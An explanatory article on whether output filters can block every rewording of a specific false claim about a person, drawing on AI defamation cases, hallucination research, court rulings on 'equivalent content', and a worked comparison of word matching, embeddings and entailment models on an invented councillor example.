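# Can output filters reliably suppress a specific false claim in all its wordings?

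## The problem: one false claim, many wordings, and a check after the model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text piece by piece, choosing each piece according to probabilities learned from a vast body of writing. ChatGPT and the AI Overviews above Google's search results run on such models. Their answers are often correct, but now and then one contains a false statement about a real person, and the same false statement may turn up the next day in other words. Once the company operating the system learns of the falsehood, it may want to make sure that no user sees it again. One way to try is an output filter, which checks every answer after the model produces it and before the user sees it.

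An early case involved Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had helped expose an international bribery scandal. The Washington Post's *ChatGPT falsely told voters their mayor was jailed for bribery* (2023) reported that ChatGPT had generated the false claim that Hood pleaded guilty to bribery and was sentenced to prison. Fortune (2023) reported that Hood had never been in prison and was the person who had raised the alarm.

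In a more recent case, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI operative, is suing Google for defamation. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) describes his allegations. According to Keene, an AI Overview in May 2025 contained the claim that he was serving "a life sentence without parole for multiple convictions". In a later one, the life sentence was for murdering three women. In June 2026 the life sentence claim reappeared, with Butner, North Carolina, as the location. Keene has not proved any of this in court. If his account is right, the false claim was still appearing more than a year after it first did, and its wording seldom stayed the same.

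Suppose that Mara Voss, an invented councillor, reported bribery and testified at the trial, but a language model keeps producing the statement "Mara Voss was convicted of taking bribes". This is the target claim, the one falsehood that the operator wants the system never to assert. A rewording is any text that asserts the claim in other words, such as "a jury found Voss guilty of accepting bribes", or the same thing in Spanish. A truthful mention contains the claim or its key words without asserting it, such as "Voss was never convicted of taking bribes" or a fact-check that quotes the rumour in order to refute it. Filtering is difficult partly because the true story and the false one share most of their words.

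### Why the falsehood comes back in new words

Training adjusts a very large set of numbers, the model's weights, until the model predicts text well. Whatever it has picked up about Voss is scattered among those weights rather than stored as a sentence, so an engineer has no clean way to find and delete it. In *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) contrast this with a database, where an engineer can locate one entry and remove it.

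The model generates the sentence only when somebody asks. It computes a probability for each possible next token, meaning a word or part of a word. The system then draws one token, adds it to the text and repeats the step, a process called sampling. If the system draws "found" rather than "convicted" after "Voss was", the rest of the sentence has to fit that word, as in "Voss was found guilty of accepting bribes".

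Operators can turn off the randomness so that the system always picks the most probable token, but the wording can still vary. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes an experiment in which researchers gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at that setting and got 80 different texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The texts differed because the number of requests a server handles at once affects the order in which it adds numbers, and that order affects rounding. The researchers changed the code and got 1,000 identical texts, though the model ran more slowly. That change would help little with Voss, because users ask about people in many different ways, and the wording of a question affects the wording of the answer.

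The statement is false partly because some facts follow no pattern. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) use birthdays as their example. Nothing else about a person predicts the date, so a model that has seen it at most once in training can do little better than guess. They show that such errors arise even if every training text is correct. If 20% of the birthday facts in the training text appear exactly once, we should expect the model to get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong after its first round of training. They argue that later training does not stop the guessing because most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for "I don't know", and developers tune their models to do well on tests.

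Errors that came only from guessing would vary. Asked three times for Kalai's birthday, one model gave three different wrong dates. A target claim, however, keeps its meaning while its wording changes. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) describes a detector that separates differences in meaning from differences in wording. It draws several answers to the same question and groups them by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. Answers with many different meanings are a warning sign. But if a model gives the same false account of Voss every time, the answers agree, and the detector treats that agreement as confidence. Farquhar and colleagues state explicitly that their method does not help with errors that a model has learned consistently. A general-purpose detector may therefore miss the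 Voss claim, so the operator needs a check aimed at that claim.

Lopsided training text is one reason a model may come to prefer a particular falsehood. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026), drawing on earlier studies, notes that such text can make a false continuation more probable than the true one, especially where the true fact is rare or sources express it inconsistently. For Voss, many pages might put the name close to "bribery" and "convicted", while perhaps only one local report would state plainly who had gone to the authorities. Hood's case may fit the same pattern, though that is a guess.

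The other source of false claims is the documents that a system looks up when it is asked a question. Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* describes this method, retrieval-augmented generation, in which the system finds relevant material and adds it to the prompt to supply information missing from the model's training. That material may be about someone else. Ashley MacIsaac, a Canadian fiddler, lost a concert booking after a Google summary falsely labelled MacIsaac a sex offender. According to The Globe and Mail's *Fiddler Ashley MacIsaac has show cancelled over Google AI-generated misinformation* (2025), the summary had blended the musician's biography with that of another man with the same last name. MacIsaac sued Google but ended the lawsuit in August 2026, as The Canadian Press' *Nova Scotia musician Ashley MacIsaac ends Google defamation lawsuit* (2026) reported. Companies can be misidentified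 too. Connor's *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers* (2026) covered the case of two Munich publishers that Google's summaries had tied to the conduct of other firms that really were shady. Such a mix-up can recur whenever a search returns the same pages, and the model writes a new summary each time.

### Where the filter sits and what it can do

The model drafts an answer to the user's prompt, the filter checks the draft, and the user receives whatever the filter releases. An operator can also intervene earlier, by placing an instruction before the prompt or by filtering the prompt itself. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (Thaker, Maurya and colleagues, 2024) considers both measures alongside output filters. In the Voss case, a prompt filter has little evidence to act on, because "Who is Mara Voss?" is an innocent question and only the draft shows whether the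 false claim has come up.

NVIDIA's *NeMo Guardrails*, a toolkit for building such checks, calls them output rails, and an NVIDIA tutorial shows two kinds in a company chatbot. The first puts the draft and the company's rules into a second request to a language model, asking whether to block the message. If the answer is yes, the user gets a fixed refusal. In the tutorial's example, this check took 0.46 seconds, about half as long as producing the draft. The second kind blocks any draft containing a word on a forbidden list. With "proprietary" on the list, it blocked a sentence about the need to keep proprietary information confidential, which the language-model check had passed. ChatGPT has had a similarly blunt filter that cut off any answer containing certain personal names, at one time including Hood's, according to an article in the AI Incident Database.

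Blocking is the simplest response to a match. The filter withholds the draft, and the user sees a refusal or an error message.

The system can also regenerate, which means asking the model for another answer. Guardrails AI's documentation page *Error and Remediation* describes an action that does this and includes information about the rule the first draft broke in the new request. The system in *RAIL Guard* (2026) similarly sends a draft back for rewriting, with feedback on what failed and why, if it scores too low on a quality scale. For Voss, the feedback might be that the draft asserted a conviction that never happened. Without such feedback, the model could repeat the claim in different words.

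Rewriting keeps the draft and corrects the offending part. In one of Microsoft's examples, a draft gives a patient's name as Kevin, the source document has Jane, and the service returns the sentence with the name corrected. According to Microsoft, when the source doesn't support a sentence, the system sends a new request to the model, which compares the sentence with the source and rewrites it to agree. If the sentence has nothing to do with the source, the system may drop it. The operator in the Voss case would have to supply a short, accurate account of the trial as the source.

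The mildest response is to leave the draft unchanged and add a correction: "Voss reported the bribery and testified at the trial; no court convicted Voss of anything."

Regenerated and rewritten answers are new model text, so they need checking too. Guardrails AI offers a combined action that repairs the draft, runs the check again and asks the model for another answer if the repaired draft fails. According to its documentation, neither regeneration nor repair works with streaming, which displays an answer while the model is still producing it. Operators who want those options have to make users wait for the whole text.

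The harm a mistake does depends on which action the filter takes. If it wrongly blocks a truthful answer, the user doesn't get that answer, while a needless correction below it merely looks odd. But no action helps unless the filter first recognises that the draft asserts the target claim, and that is the hard part.

The main alternative to an output filter is to change the model's weights, through further training or a targeted edit, so that the model is less likely to draft the claim. A filter leaves the weights unchanged, so the model can keep drafting the claim and the filter has to catch it every time.

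### Counting the errors

Many filters score how closely each draft matches the target claim and treat it as a match if the score is above a threshold the operator picks. Suppose someone tests such a filter on 20 texts about Voss, ten that assert the target claim in various wordings and ten that are truthful. The counts below are made up for illustration.

| | Blocked | Let through | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
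| Asserts the target claim | 9 | 1 | 10 |
| Does not assert it | 3 | 7 | 10 |
| Total | 12 | 8 | 20 |

The filter catches 9 of the 10 texts that assert the claim. This share, 90%, is its recall, and the remaining 10% is its miss rate. The text it missed might have read "Voss began a prison sentence for pocketing a developer's money", which doesn't use the words "convicted" or "bribes".

The false positive rate, calculated from the other row, is the share of texts *not* asserting the claim that the filter blocks anyway, here 3 out of 10, or 30%. The filter would probably block "Voss was never convicted of taking bribes", since it differs from the target claim by little more than one word.

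Precision is calculated from the first column. Of the 12 texts that the filter blocked, 9 asserted the claim, so precision is 75%. Precision differs from recall, though the two are easy to confuse. A filter that correctly blocked one text and no others would have perfect precision but miss the other nine texts that assert the claim.

Moving the threshold trades one kind of error for another. With a stricter standard for a match, the same filter might block seven of the ten false texts and one of the truthful ones, which lowers recall to 70% and the false positive rate to 10%. With a looser standard, it might block all ten false texts but also six truthful ones. The operator can choose any threshold, but that choice doesn't improve the filter's ability to tell the two groups apart, which depends on how well the scores separate them.

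*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) points out that a guard can trivially let no forbidden output through by blocking everything, or withhold nothing legitimate by passing everything. An operator could come close to the first extreme by suppressing every answer that contains the name Voss. Voss is unlikely to want that, because it would also suppress the fact that Voss reported the bribery.

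The question is whether an output filter, given one target claim known in advance, can catch nearly every rewording of it, including translations, and still let nearly every truthful mention through. The relevant wordings are those that arise in ordinary use; deliberate attempts to defeat a filter are a separate problem. The false positive rate that matters is the one on truthful mentions, since almost any filter can leave texts on unrelated subjects alone.

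## What counts as the same claim

Filtering the Voss claim, or counting how often the filter misses it, requires a rule for which answers count as a match. "Voss served two years for bribery" is a stronger claim than "Voss was convicted of taking bribes", and "Voss has a criminal record" is a weaker one. A sensible rule treats the stronger and weaker claims differently.

### Entailment in one direction and in both

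One statement entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Voss owns a red car" entails "Voss owns a car", but the reverse doesn't hold, because the car might be blue. Two statements that entail each other are true in exactly the same circumstances, so mutual entailment is a natural definition of making the same claim in different words.

Establishing an entailment often takes background knowledge as well as grammar and a dictionary. To infer from "Voss went to prison for bribery" that Voss was convicted, a reader has to know that courts imprison people for an offence only after convicting them of it. The definition therefore has to include such knowledge. Let T be the target claim, X the text, and K the knowledge that ordinary readers share. X makes the same claim as T if K and X together entail T, and K and T together entail X.

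K should include word meanings, how trials work, and who holds which public office. It must leave out the truth about the bribery case, even though the operator knows it. If K included the fact that Voss reported the bribery, the sentence "Voss never told anyone about the bribery" would contradict K. In standard logic, contradictory premises entail every statement, so the sentence would wrongly count as asserting that Voss was convicted. Leaving out the true story also fits K's purpose, since most people who ask a chatbot who Voss is don't know that story.

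Requiring entailment in both directions would make a filter too narrow. "Voss served two years for bribery" entails that Voss was convicted, but the conviction doesn't entail two years in prison, because a court might have imposed a fine. The strict definition therefore treats these as different claims, but the filter should still block the sentence about prison, because anyone who believes it will also believe that Voss was convicted. A filter needs only the first half of the definition, by which a text asserts the target claim if what it puts forward as true, together with K, entails T. This covers exact rewordings and every stronger claim, such as "Voss is appealing the bribery conviction".

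Stronger claims are probably common, because answers about a person tend to include details. In the Keene case, an operator who had targeted the version with the three murders would have had no grounds for blocking the later version, whose only added detail was a location. The safer target is the weakest false statement that all the versions share, which here is that Keene is serving a life sentence.

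A claim that is weaker than the target claim counts as a different claim. If Voss was convicted of taking bribes, then Voss has a criminal record, but someone can have a criminal record for another crime. The claim that Voss has a criminal record is also false and might hurt Voss just as much, but an operator who wants to suppress it has to list it as a separate target claim. The operator can't keep adding weaker claims indefinitely, because some of them, such as "Voss was involved in a bribery case," are true.

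### Assertion, presupposition and insinuation

A truthful answer can quote the false claim word for word, so a filter has to determine what an answer asserts before it can check what the answer entails.

Some sentences convey the claim while seeming to be about something else. "Voss's bribery conviction ended a long career" is about a career, but it takes the conviction for granted. Linguists call this presupposition, and they test for it by turning the sentence into a negative or a question. "Voss's bribery conviction did not end a long career" and "Did Voss's bribery conviction end a long career?" both still presuppose the conviction. Ordinary entailments don't survive this test. "Voss served two years for bribery" entails a conviction, but "Voss did not serve two years for bribery" leaves open whether there was one.

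Readers pick up a presupposed falsehood as easily as a stated one, so a filter should treat a presupposed claim as an assertion. It therefore shouldn't let every denial and every question through. For example, if a chatbot ends its answer by suggesting the follow-up question "When did Voss get out of prison for bribery?", it has passed on the false claim by presupposing it.

An insinuation leads readers to a conclusion without committing the writer to it. For example, most people who read "Since the verdict in the bribery trial, Voss has seen the family only on visiting days" will picture a prison. But the sentence could also be true if Voss were in hospital, and the writer could add that explanation without contradicting anything. A writer who states "Voss served two years for bribery" can't add "but no court convicted Voss" without a contradiction.

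Insinuations vary in strength. "Voss's name came up often at the bribery trial" might make a suspicious reader think Voss was involved in bribery, but it could also describe an important witness. Neither this sentence nor the one about visiting days entails the target claim, so a rule based strictly on entailment would let both through. It seems reasonable to make an exception for hints that leave an ordinary reader with only one conclusion, and so to treat the sentence about visiting days as an assertion but not the one about Voss's name. That is a judgement call on which careful people could disagree.

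### Twelve texts for trying out a filter

The texts in this table are a small test of these distinctions. Eight assert the target claim, counting the insinuation, and four are truthful mentions. Unless the table gives another setting, each text is part of an answer to "Who is Mara Voss?"

| Kind | Text | Why it might fool a filter |
|---|---|---|
| **Asserts the claim** | | |
| Verbatim | "Mara Voss was convicted of taking bribes." | It shouldn't |
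| Synonyms | "The councillor was found guilty of accepting kickbacks." | The name, "convicted" and "bribes" are all missing |
| Translation | "Mara Voss fue condenada por aceptar sobornos." | Only the name is the same |
| Pronoun | "Mara Voss took money from a developer in return for votes. In March a jury convicted her of it." | Neither sentence makes the whole claim alone |
| Description | "The member for Harbour Ward was convicted of taking bribes." | The reader has to know who holds the seat |
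| Stronger claim | "Voss served two years for bribery." | The conviction follows only from how courts work |
| Bare answer | "Yes", in reply to "Was Voss convicted?" | The claim is in the user's question |
| Insinuation | "Since the verdict in the bribery trial, Voss has seen the family only on visiting days." | The conviction is only a hint |
| **Truthful mention** | | |
| Denial | "Voss was never convicted of taking bribes." | It adds one word to the claim |
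| Quotation | "The rumour that 'Mara Voss was convicted of taking bribes' is false." | It contains the claim word for word |
| True neighbour | "Voss testified at the trial where a colleague was convicted of bribery." | The name, the verdict and the offence all appear |
| Question | "Was Voss convicted of taking bribes?", as a heading above a correct account | It has nearly the same words in another order |

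A filter that only counted shared words would rate the denial a far better match than the translation, which is the wrong way round.

Several of the texts have no definite meaning without context. "The councillor" could be anyone until the user's question or an earlier sentence identifies the person. The meaning of "Yes" depends entirely on the prompt, and even the prompt in the table doesn't name the offence. Readers assume it is bribery because that was the subject of the only trial they associate with Voss. The same answer would be true in reply to "Did Voss report the bribery?" The heading in the last row would become part of an assertion if the next word were "Yes" and part of a denial if it were "No". Because the same words can assert the claim in one conversation and not in another, a filter has to check the prompt and the whole answer.

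Twelve texts are enough to show which kinds of wording a filter has trouble with, but far too few to measure its recall. One extra miss among the eight assertions lowers recall by 12.5 percentage points. The mix of texts is also artificial, and real users might see a hundred stronger claims for every insinuation, or the reverse.

### Does logic rule out a perfect filter?

There is an argument that no filter could ever sort all texts correctly. It starts from the fact that a claim can be reworded in infinitely many ways, since anyone can make a new wording from an old one by adding a detail: a jury convicted Voss on a Tuesday, on a wet Tuesday, on a wet Tuesday in March. Because nobody can list them all, the filter has to follow a general procedure that takes any text and returns yes or no.

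The rest of the argument uses first-order logic, a formal language for exact reasoning. It has names, properties and relations, connecting words such as "not", "and" and "if", and the quantifiers "all" and "some". In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing independently proved that entailment in this language is undecidable, which means that no procedure can correctly determine in finite time, for every pair of statements, whether the first entails the second.

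A program can eventually confirm any entailment that holds, because Kurt Gödel had shown a few years earlier that every such entailment has a proof, and the program can work through all possible proofs until it finds one. When the entailment does not hold, the search may never end, and there is no general way to tell a slow search from one that will never end. Turing proved this by showing how to turn the description of any program into a pair of statements such that the first entails the second exactly when the program eventually stops. He had already shown that no procedure can predict, for every program, whether it will stop. English can express whatever first-order logic can, so the argument concludes that no filter can decide for every English text whether it entails the claim about Voss.

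In principle, the problem doesn't get easier when the second statement is always the same. A set of premises that mentions neither Voss nor convictions entails the target claim exactly when the premises contradict one another. If they are consistent, they could all be true in a world where no court convicted Voss. If they contradict one another, they entail every statement. A filter that was always right about this one claim could therefore be used to determine whether any such set of premises is consistent, which the result of Church and Turing also rules out.

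The logic is sound, but it has little bearing on an operator's actual problem, partly because operators limit the length of answers. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 possible texts of 100 tokens. That is too many to list, but the number is finite, and for any finite set of texts, a table that classifies each one correctly exists in the mathematical sense. Undecidability arises only when statements can be any length. The theorem therefore doesn't prove the filter impossible, though this doesn't help anyone build one.

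In practice, the texts that defeat every procedure would not damage Voss. An example is "Voss was convicted of taking bribes if the following program ever stops", followed by a long piece of code. Readers can't work out whether the program stops either, so they learn nothing about Voss. The entailments that matter are the ones an ordinary reader sees at once, and these take very few steps. For example, if Voss served a sentence for bribery, and anyone who served a sentence for an offence was convicted of it, then Voss was convicted of bribery.

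Reasoning of this kind is decidable if the background knowledge consists of simple if-then rules about people and offences that already have names. With ten people, five offences and the two relations "served a sentence for" and "was convicted of", there are only 100 possible facts, so a program that keeps applying the rules will eventually produce nothing new and can stop.

The theorem also doesn't establish how often a filter must err. Voss would be very happy with an imperfect filter that is wrong about one text in a billion. An operator can also set a time limit and block any answer the filter hasn't cleared by then, which turns possible misses into false positives.

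The hard part is turning an answer in ordinary prose into definite statements to which logic can be applied. This requires working out whom "the councillor" refers to, whether the answer repeats a rumour or endorses it, and what readers already know. No theorem shows that a program must do this worse than a careful person. But careful people disagree about some texts, and for the sentence about visiting days there may be no correct verdict for the filter to match. For texts that do have a correct verdict, measurement is needed to determine whether filters are good enough.

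### How courts draw the line

Judges face a similar problem when they order someone not to repeat a statement. An order limited to the exact words would be easy to evade by rewording, but a broad one might forbid statements that are true or that no court has ruled on.

The leading European case concerned a Facebook user's comment that insulted and defamed Eva Glawischnig-Piesczek, then a Green member of the Austrian parliament. She wanted Facebook to remove the comment and any others with the same wording or "equivalent content". An EU directive forbids countries from making online hosts monitor everything their users post, so Austria's Supreme Court asked the EU's Court of Justice how far an order to remove such comments could go.

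Maciej Szpunar, the Advocate General who advised the court, thought judges could make Facebook search all users' posts for identical comments, because this takes no sophisticated technology. He thought they could make it search for equivalent comments only in the original user's posts, because searching everyone's would be costly and would lead to censorship (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General’s Opinion in Case C-18/18*, press release, 2019).

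In its October 2019 judgment, the court did not adopt the limit to one user. *Facebook can be compelled to track illegal content worldwide* (Chochon, 2019) explains that the court allowed orders against equivalent content, which it defined as "information conveying a message the content of which remains essentially unchanged". Such orders must not require the host to assess the content independently, though the host may use automated search tools. Facebook and digital rights activists objected that the concept of equivalent content was vague and could lead to severe restrictions on free expression.

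The verbatim text and the version with synonyms would probably count as equivalent under this definition. The stronger claim is less certain to count, because it adds two years in prison. The quotation contains the exact forbidden sentence, and a host can only tell that it is harmless by considering the words around it, which begins to look like an assessment. The condition limits the host's duty to cases that are easy to recognise, so it isn't evidence that software recognises rewordings well.

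Seven years later, the extent of that duty is again before the EU court. A false quotation attributed to Renate Künast, a German Green politician, has circulated on Facebook since at least 2015. In a 2010 television discussion, the author Thilo Sarrazin got another guest's surname wrong, and Künast replied that integration starts with Sarrazin, as a German, remembering the name. The false version has her saying that it starts with Germans learning Turkish. *Künast-Klage gegen Meta* (Nicolaus, 2026) reports that Künast wants Meta, Facebook's owner, to find and delete posts with the same meaning without waiting for someone to report each one. At the hearing, she said that a private person can't hire 30 people to look for such posts around the world.

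Künast won an injunction in the lower courts, according to the law firm newsletter Loschelder's *EuGH* (2026). In February 2025 Germany's highest civil court, the Bundesgerichtshof, paused the case pending an EU ruling about a Romanian classified-ads site (Etteldorf, *Federal Supreme Court suspends proceedings on social networks’ liability for memes*, 2025). Someone had posted a fake advertisement for sexual services on the site, using a real woman's photos and phone number. The EU court decided in December 2025 that the site shared responsibility for the advertisement under data protection law and could not rely on the usual exemption for hosts. Loschelder cautions that the reasoning may not apply to a social network. On 27 October 2026 the Bundesgerichtshof sent its own questions to the EU court, so the dispute over posts with the same meaning remains open.

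These cases are about what users write. When a chatbot produces the falsehood, German courts have treated it as the company's own statement. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued a preliminary injunction against xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok. heise's *LG Hamburg* reports that Grok had falsely claimed that Campact, a campaign group funded by private donations, was financed by taxpayers. According to Hogan Lovells' *Campact v. XAI (Regional Court Hamburg)*, the judges found it irrelevant that an AI had written the post. Users might even trust such a post more, since the chatbot described its statements as based on facts.

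When heise later asked Grok whether taxes fund Campact, Grok correctly answered that they don't and added that misinformation on the subject was circulating. Grok mentioned the false claim only to reject it, but answering just "yes" would have repeated the claim without using any of its words.

The most detailed ruling so far concerns two Munich publishers whose names Google's AI Overviews had tied to other firms' misconduct. On 28 May 2026, LG München I (2026), one of the city's two regional courts, barred eight claims about one publisher and seven about the other. The judges described each claim by its content, for example that the publisher lures customers into subscription traps. They tied the list to particular texts by adding that the ban covers these claims "as shown below", followed by images of the overviews. Google had objected that the request was too vague because it didn't specify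 the search terms. The judges replied that the texts shown made it clear enough which statements were at issue.

The first item on the list shows how much work it takes to cover a claim by its content. One overview began by saying that the publisher was known for dubious practices, and the other began by saying that there were indications of fraud schemes. A publisher can be known for fraud, or show signs of it, without having committed it. The ban therefore names all three claims: that the publisher uses fraud schemes or dubious practices, that it is known for them, and that there are indications of them. An operator listing target claims for a filter would have to do the same. The judgment contains no formula for how far a future overview could depart from the texts shown and still violate the ban.

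By the time of the judgment, newer overviews warned users not to confuse the publisher with the dubious firm, and Google argued that there was no longer any risk of repetition. The judges disagreed because Google had not given a binding promise with a penalty attached and, by its own account, could not rule out that its algorithms would show the statements again. According to the publishers, a search eight days after their warning letter had still produced a text similar in its main points. Each violation of the ban can cost Google up to 250,000 euros.

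The judges also thought that Google could check its overviews, at least by comparing them with the web pages they draw on. This finding concerns what the law can expect of Google, and the court didn't test any filter. The ruling differs from the Facebook case because the rule against independent assessments protects hosts, and LG München I held that Google could not claim a host's exemption for text its own system had composed. If higher courts agree, AI companies may have to suppress rewordings that a social network could leave up until someone reported them.

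Appeal courts may not agree. Tech Times' *Google Will Appeal a German Ruling That Makes It Legally Liable* (2026) reported in June that Google had announced it would appeal. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists a similar decision by the higher regional court in Hamm, which was based on unfair-competition law and can be appealed to the Bundesgerichtshof.

LG München I applied a standard for insinuation close to the one used for the twelve texts. The publishers had also asked the court to ban the claim that they sell subscriptions and collect debts in a dubious way. Neither overview contained this claim, and the judges considered it at most an opinion that readers might form themselves. A court can bar an implied claim only if it is a claim of fact and the text leaves readers no other conclusion. Otherwise writers would have to reject in advance every conclusion that someone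 might draw.

German law is stricter about wording that is openly ambiguous. The Bundesgerichtshof (2025) held that a court should in principle grant an injunction if even one reading of a statement violates someone's personality rights, as long as that reading is not far-fetched. A model could easily write "Voss's bribery case ended in a conviction". This is true if it means the case that Voss reported and false if it means a case against Voss. The second reading is not far-fetched, so Voss could probably have the sentence banned. The sentence about visiting days is not ambiguous in this way, so Voss would have to show that readers can't avoid the conclusion. Voss would probably succeed, because few people who read about a verdict and visiting days will think of a hospital.

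## How a filter decides: word matching, embeddings, entailment models and model judges

A filter needs a program that can apply its rule for what counts as the same claim. Four mechanisms can do this, and they differ greatly in how much compute they need. Word matching needs almost none per answer, embeddings and entailment models usually need a small neural network, and a model judge needs a call to a second language model.

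### Word matching

The simplest filter is a pattern, a written rule about which words a text must contain to be blocked. A pattern for Voss might block any sentence that contains "Voss", a conviction word ("convicted", "found guilty" or "jailed") and a word beginning with "brib". Of the eight test texts that assert the claim, this pattern catches only the verbatim one, because each of the others lacks at least one of these three elements. It also blocks all four truthful mentions, because they contain all three.

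Jaccard overlap gives a score instead of a yes or no. The program ignores capitals and punctuation, turns the target claim into a set of words A and the text into a set of words B, and divides the number of words in both sets by the number in either:

J(A, B) = |A ∩ B| / |A ∪ B|

The target claim, "Mara Voss was convicted of taking bribes", has seven words. "Mara Voss was never convicted of taking bribes" has the same seven plus "never", so the denial scores 7/8, or 0.88. "The councillor was found guilty of accepting kickbacks" shares only "was" and "of" with the target. Together the two sentences contain 13 different words, so this rewording scores 2/13, or 0.15.

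| Text | Asserts the claim? | Jaccard score |
|---|---|---|
| Verbatim | Yes | 7/7 = 1.00 |
| Denial, with the first name added | No | 7/8 = 0.88 |
| Question | No | 6/7 = 0.86 |
| Quotation | No | 7/12 = 0.58 |
| Description | Yes | 5/12 = 0.42 |
| True neighbour | No | 4/15 = 0.27 |
| Pronoun | Yes | 4/20 = 0.20 |
| Translation | Yes | 2/12 = 0.17 |
| Synonyms | Yes | 2/13 = 0.15 |
| Stronger claim | Yes | 1/12 = 0.08 |
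| Insinuation | Yes | 1/20 = 0.05 |
| Bare answer | Yes | 0/8 = 0.00 |

Except for the verbatim text, this order is nearly the reverse of the one the operator wants. A threshold of 0.5 catches one assertion but blocks three truthful mentions. Any threshold low enough to catch a third assertion blocks all four truthful mentions.

Long answers can score low even when they contain the target claim. If an answer contains 200 different words and one of its sentences is the claim, the whole answer scores only 7/200. The program therefore has to compare the claim with each sentence separately.

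Comparing n-grams, which are runs of n neighbouring words, takes some account of word order. With pairs of words, the question's score drops from 0.86 to 3/8, because "was Voss convicted" and "Voss was convicted" contain different pairs. But the denial still scores 5/8, and the version with synonyms drops to zero. Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, gives an example of the underlying problem. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" mean the same but share no words, while deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses its meaning.

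Word matching works well when the operator wants to suppress a name. Thaker and colleagues tried to withhold everything a model had learned about certain fictional authors. A search for the authors' names withheld 92 to 100% of the answers it was supposed to and none of the others, about as well as GPT-4 did. The search worked because nearly every question contained the name of exactly one author. For Voss, the equivalent would be blocking every answer about the councillor, true or false.

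### Embeddings

An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, often several hundred of them, so that texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists. The operator computes the list for the target claim once and stores it. For each new answer, the program computes a list for every sentence, compares each with the stored one and blocks the answer if the highest similarity exceeds the threshold. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between two lists u and v:

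cos(u, v) = (u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_Dv_D) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

Here each list has D numbers, and ‖u‖ is the square root of the sum of the squares of u's numbers. The result is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles.

A made-up example shows how a denial gets a high score. Suppose an embedding has three numbers, which measure how much a text is about bribery, how much it is about prison, and whether it affirms (1) or denies (−1) the claim. The target claim might be (9, 3, 1) and its denial (9, 3, −1), which gives a cosine of 89/91, or 0.98. "Voss served two years for bribery" also affirms the claim but is more about prison, so it might be (6, 7, 1), and its cosine with the target is 0.86. Real embeddings don't have such neatly labelled numbers, but they often behave this way.

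Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, used nine embedding models to compare "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase and with its negation. Eight models scored the negation as more similar to the original than the paraphrase was, and the ninth scored the two equally. One of the eight gave the negation 0.94 and the paraphrase 0.89, so any threshold that caught the paraphrase would also have caught the negation. Over a larger set of sentence pairs that people had rated as nearly equivalent, the paraphrase scored higher than the negation in only 77% of cases on average.

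This happens because these models learn what words mean from the words that tend to appear around them, as *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) explains, and a sentence and its negation appear in much the same contexts. Cao adds that the models give topic and sentence structure more weight than negation. A single "not" may barely change the embedding of a long sentence. In an example from *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) about grants for Fulbright scholars, changing "may" to "may very well" gave a cosine similarity of 0.96 with the original sentence, while negating the sentence gave 0.98.

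Embeddings can also have trouble with swapped roles, because sentences like "Voss reported the developer" and "The developer reported Voss" have the same words and topic. The simplest embedding method averages the lists of numbers for a sentence's words, so word order has no effect. Modern models do take order into account, but if most of the numbers reflect the topic, swapping the roles can't change the embedding much.

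On the twelve texts, an embedding model trained on several languages should handle the translation much better than word matching does, and the synonyms and the stronger claim somewhat better. It would probably still miss the bare "Yes" and perhaps the insinuation. All four truthful mentions concern Voss, a bribery trial and a conviction, so a threshold loose enough to catch most of the assertions would probably block all four. Embeddings are therefore good for finding answers on the right subject, but poor for deciding which of them to block.

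### Entailment models

An entailment model takes two texts as a single input and estimates whether the first entails the second. An embedding model compresses each text before any comparison takes place, whereas an entailment model processes the words of both together, so one "never" can reverse the result. Developers train it on pairs that people have labelled as entailment, contradiction or neither. For a new pair, the model produces a raw score for each label, here called a, b and c in that order, and a standard formula turns them into probabilities:

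p(entailment) = e^a / (e^a + e^b + e^c)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that "Voss served two years for bribery" gets raw scores of 3, −1 and 1 when paired with the target claim. The probability of entailment is then 0.87. If the denial gets −1, 4 and 0, its probability is below 0.01. A threshold of 0.5 would sort both correctly.

The entailment model has to receive the answer first and the claim second. In the reverse order, it would miss the answer about the two years in prison and flag "Voss has a criminal record".

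A filter can miss one false sentence among forty true ones in a long answer, so it splits the answer into sentences, tests each against the claim and keeps the highest probability. But many sentences make no sense alone. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, give the example "This is not considered overpopulation", which nobody can check without knowing what "this" is. When they gathered statements from 14 fact-checking test sets, they discarded about 42% because a language model judged them ambiguous or uncheckable on their own.

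To fix this, the filter can replace pronouns and descriptions with names before splitting the text. "In March a jury convicted her of it" becomes "In March a jury convicted Mara Voss of taking money from a developer in return for votes". A language model can do this if the operator supplies the descriptions that refer to Voss, such as "the member for Harbour Ward". Mistakes at this step can turn a true answer into a false one. In "Voss testified against another councillor. The jury convicted the councillor of bribery", replacing "the councillor" with Voss's name creates the claim the filter is looking for. Splitting can also separate a falsehood from its correction, as in "One rumour is completely untrue. It is that Voss was convicted of taking bribes."

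A good entailment model that handles Spanish should catch six of the eight assertions if the names are filled in, missing the insinuation and the bare "Yes". It should let through the denial, the true neighbour and the question. The result for the quotation is less certain, because it contains the claim word for word and only "rumour" and "false" show that the writer rejects it.

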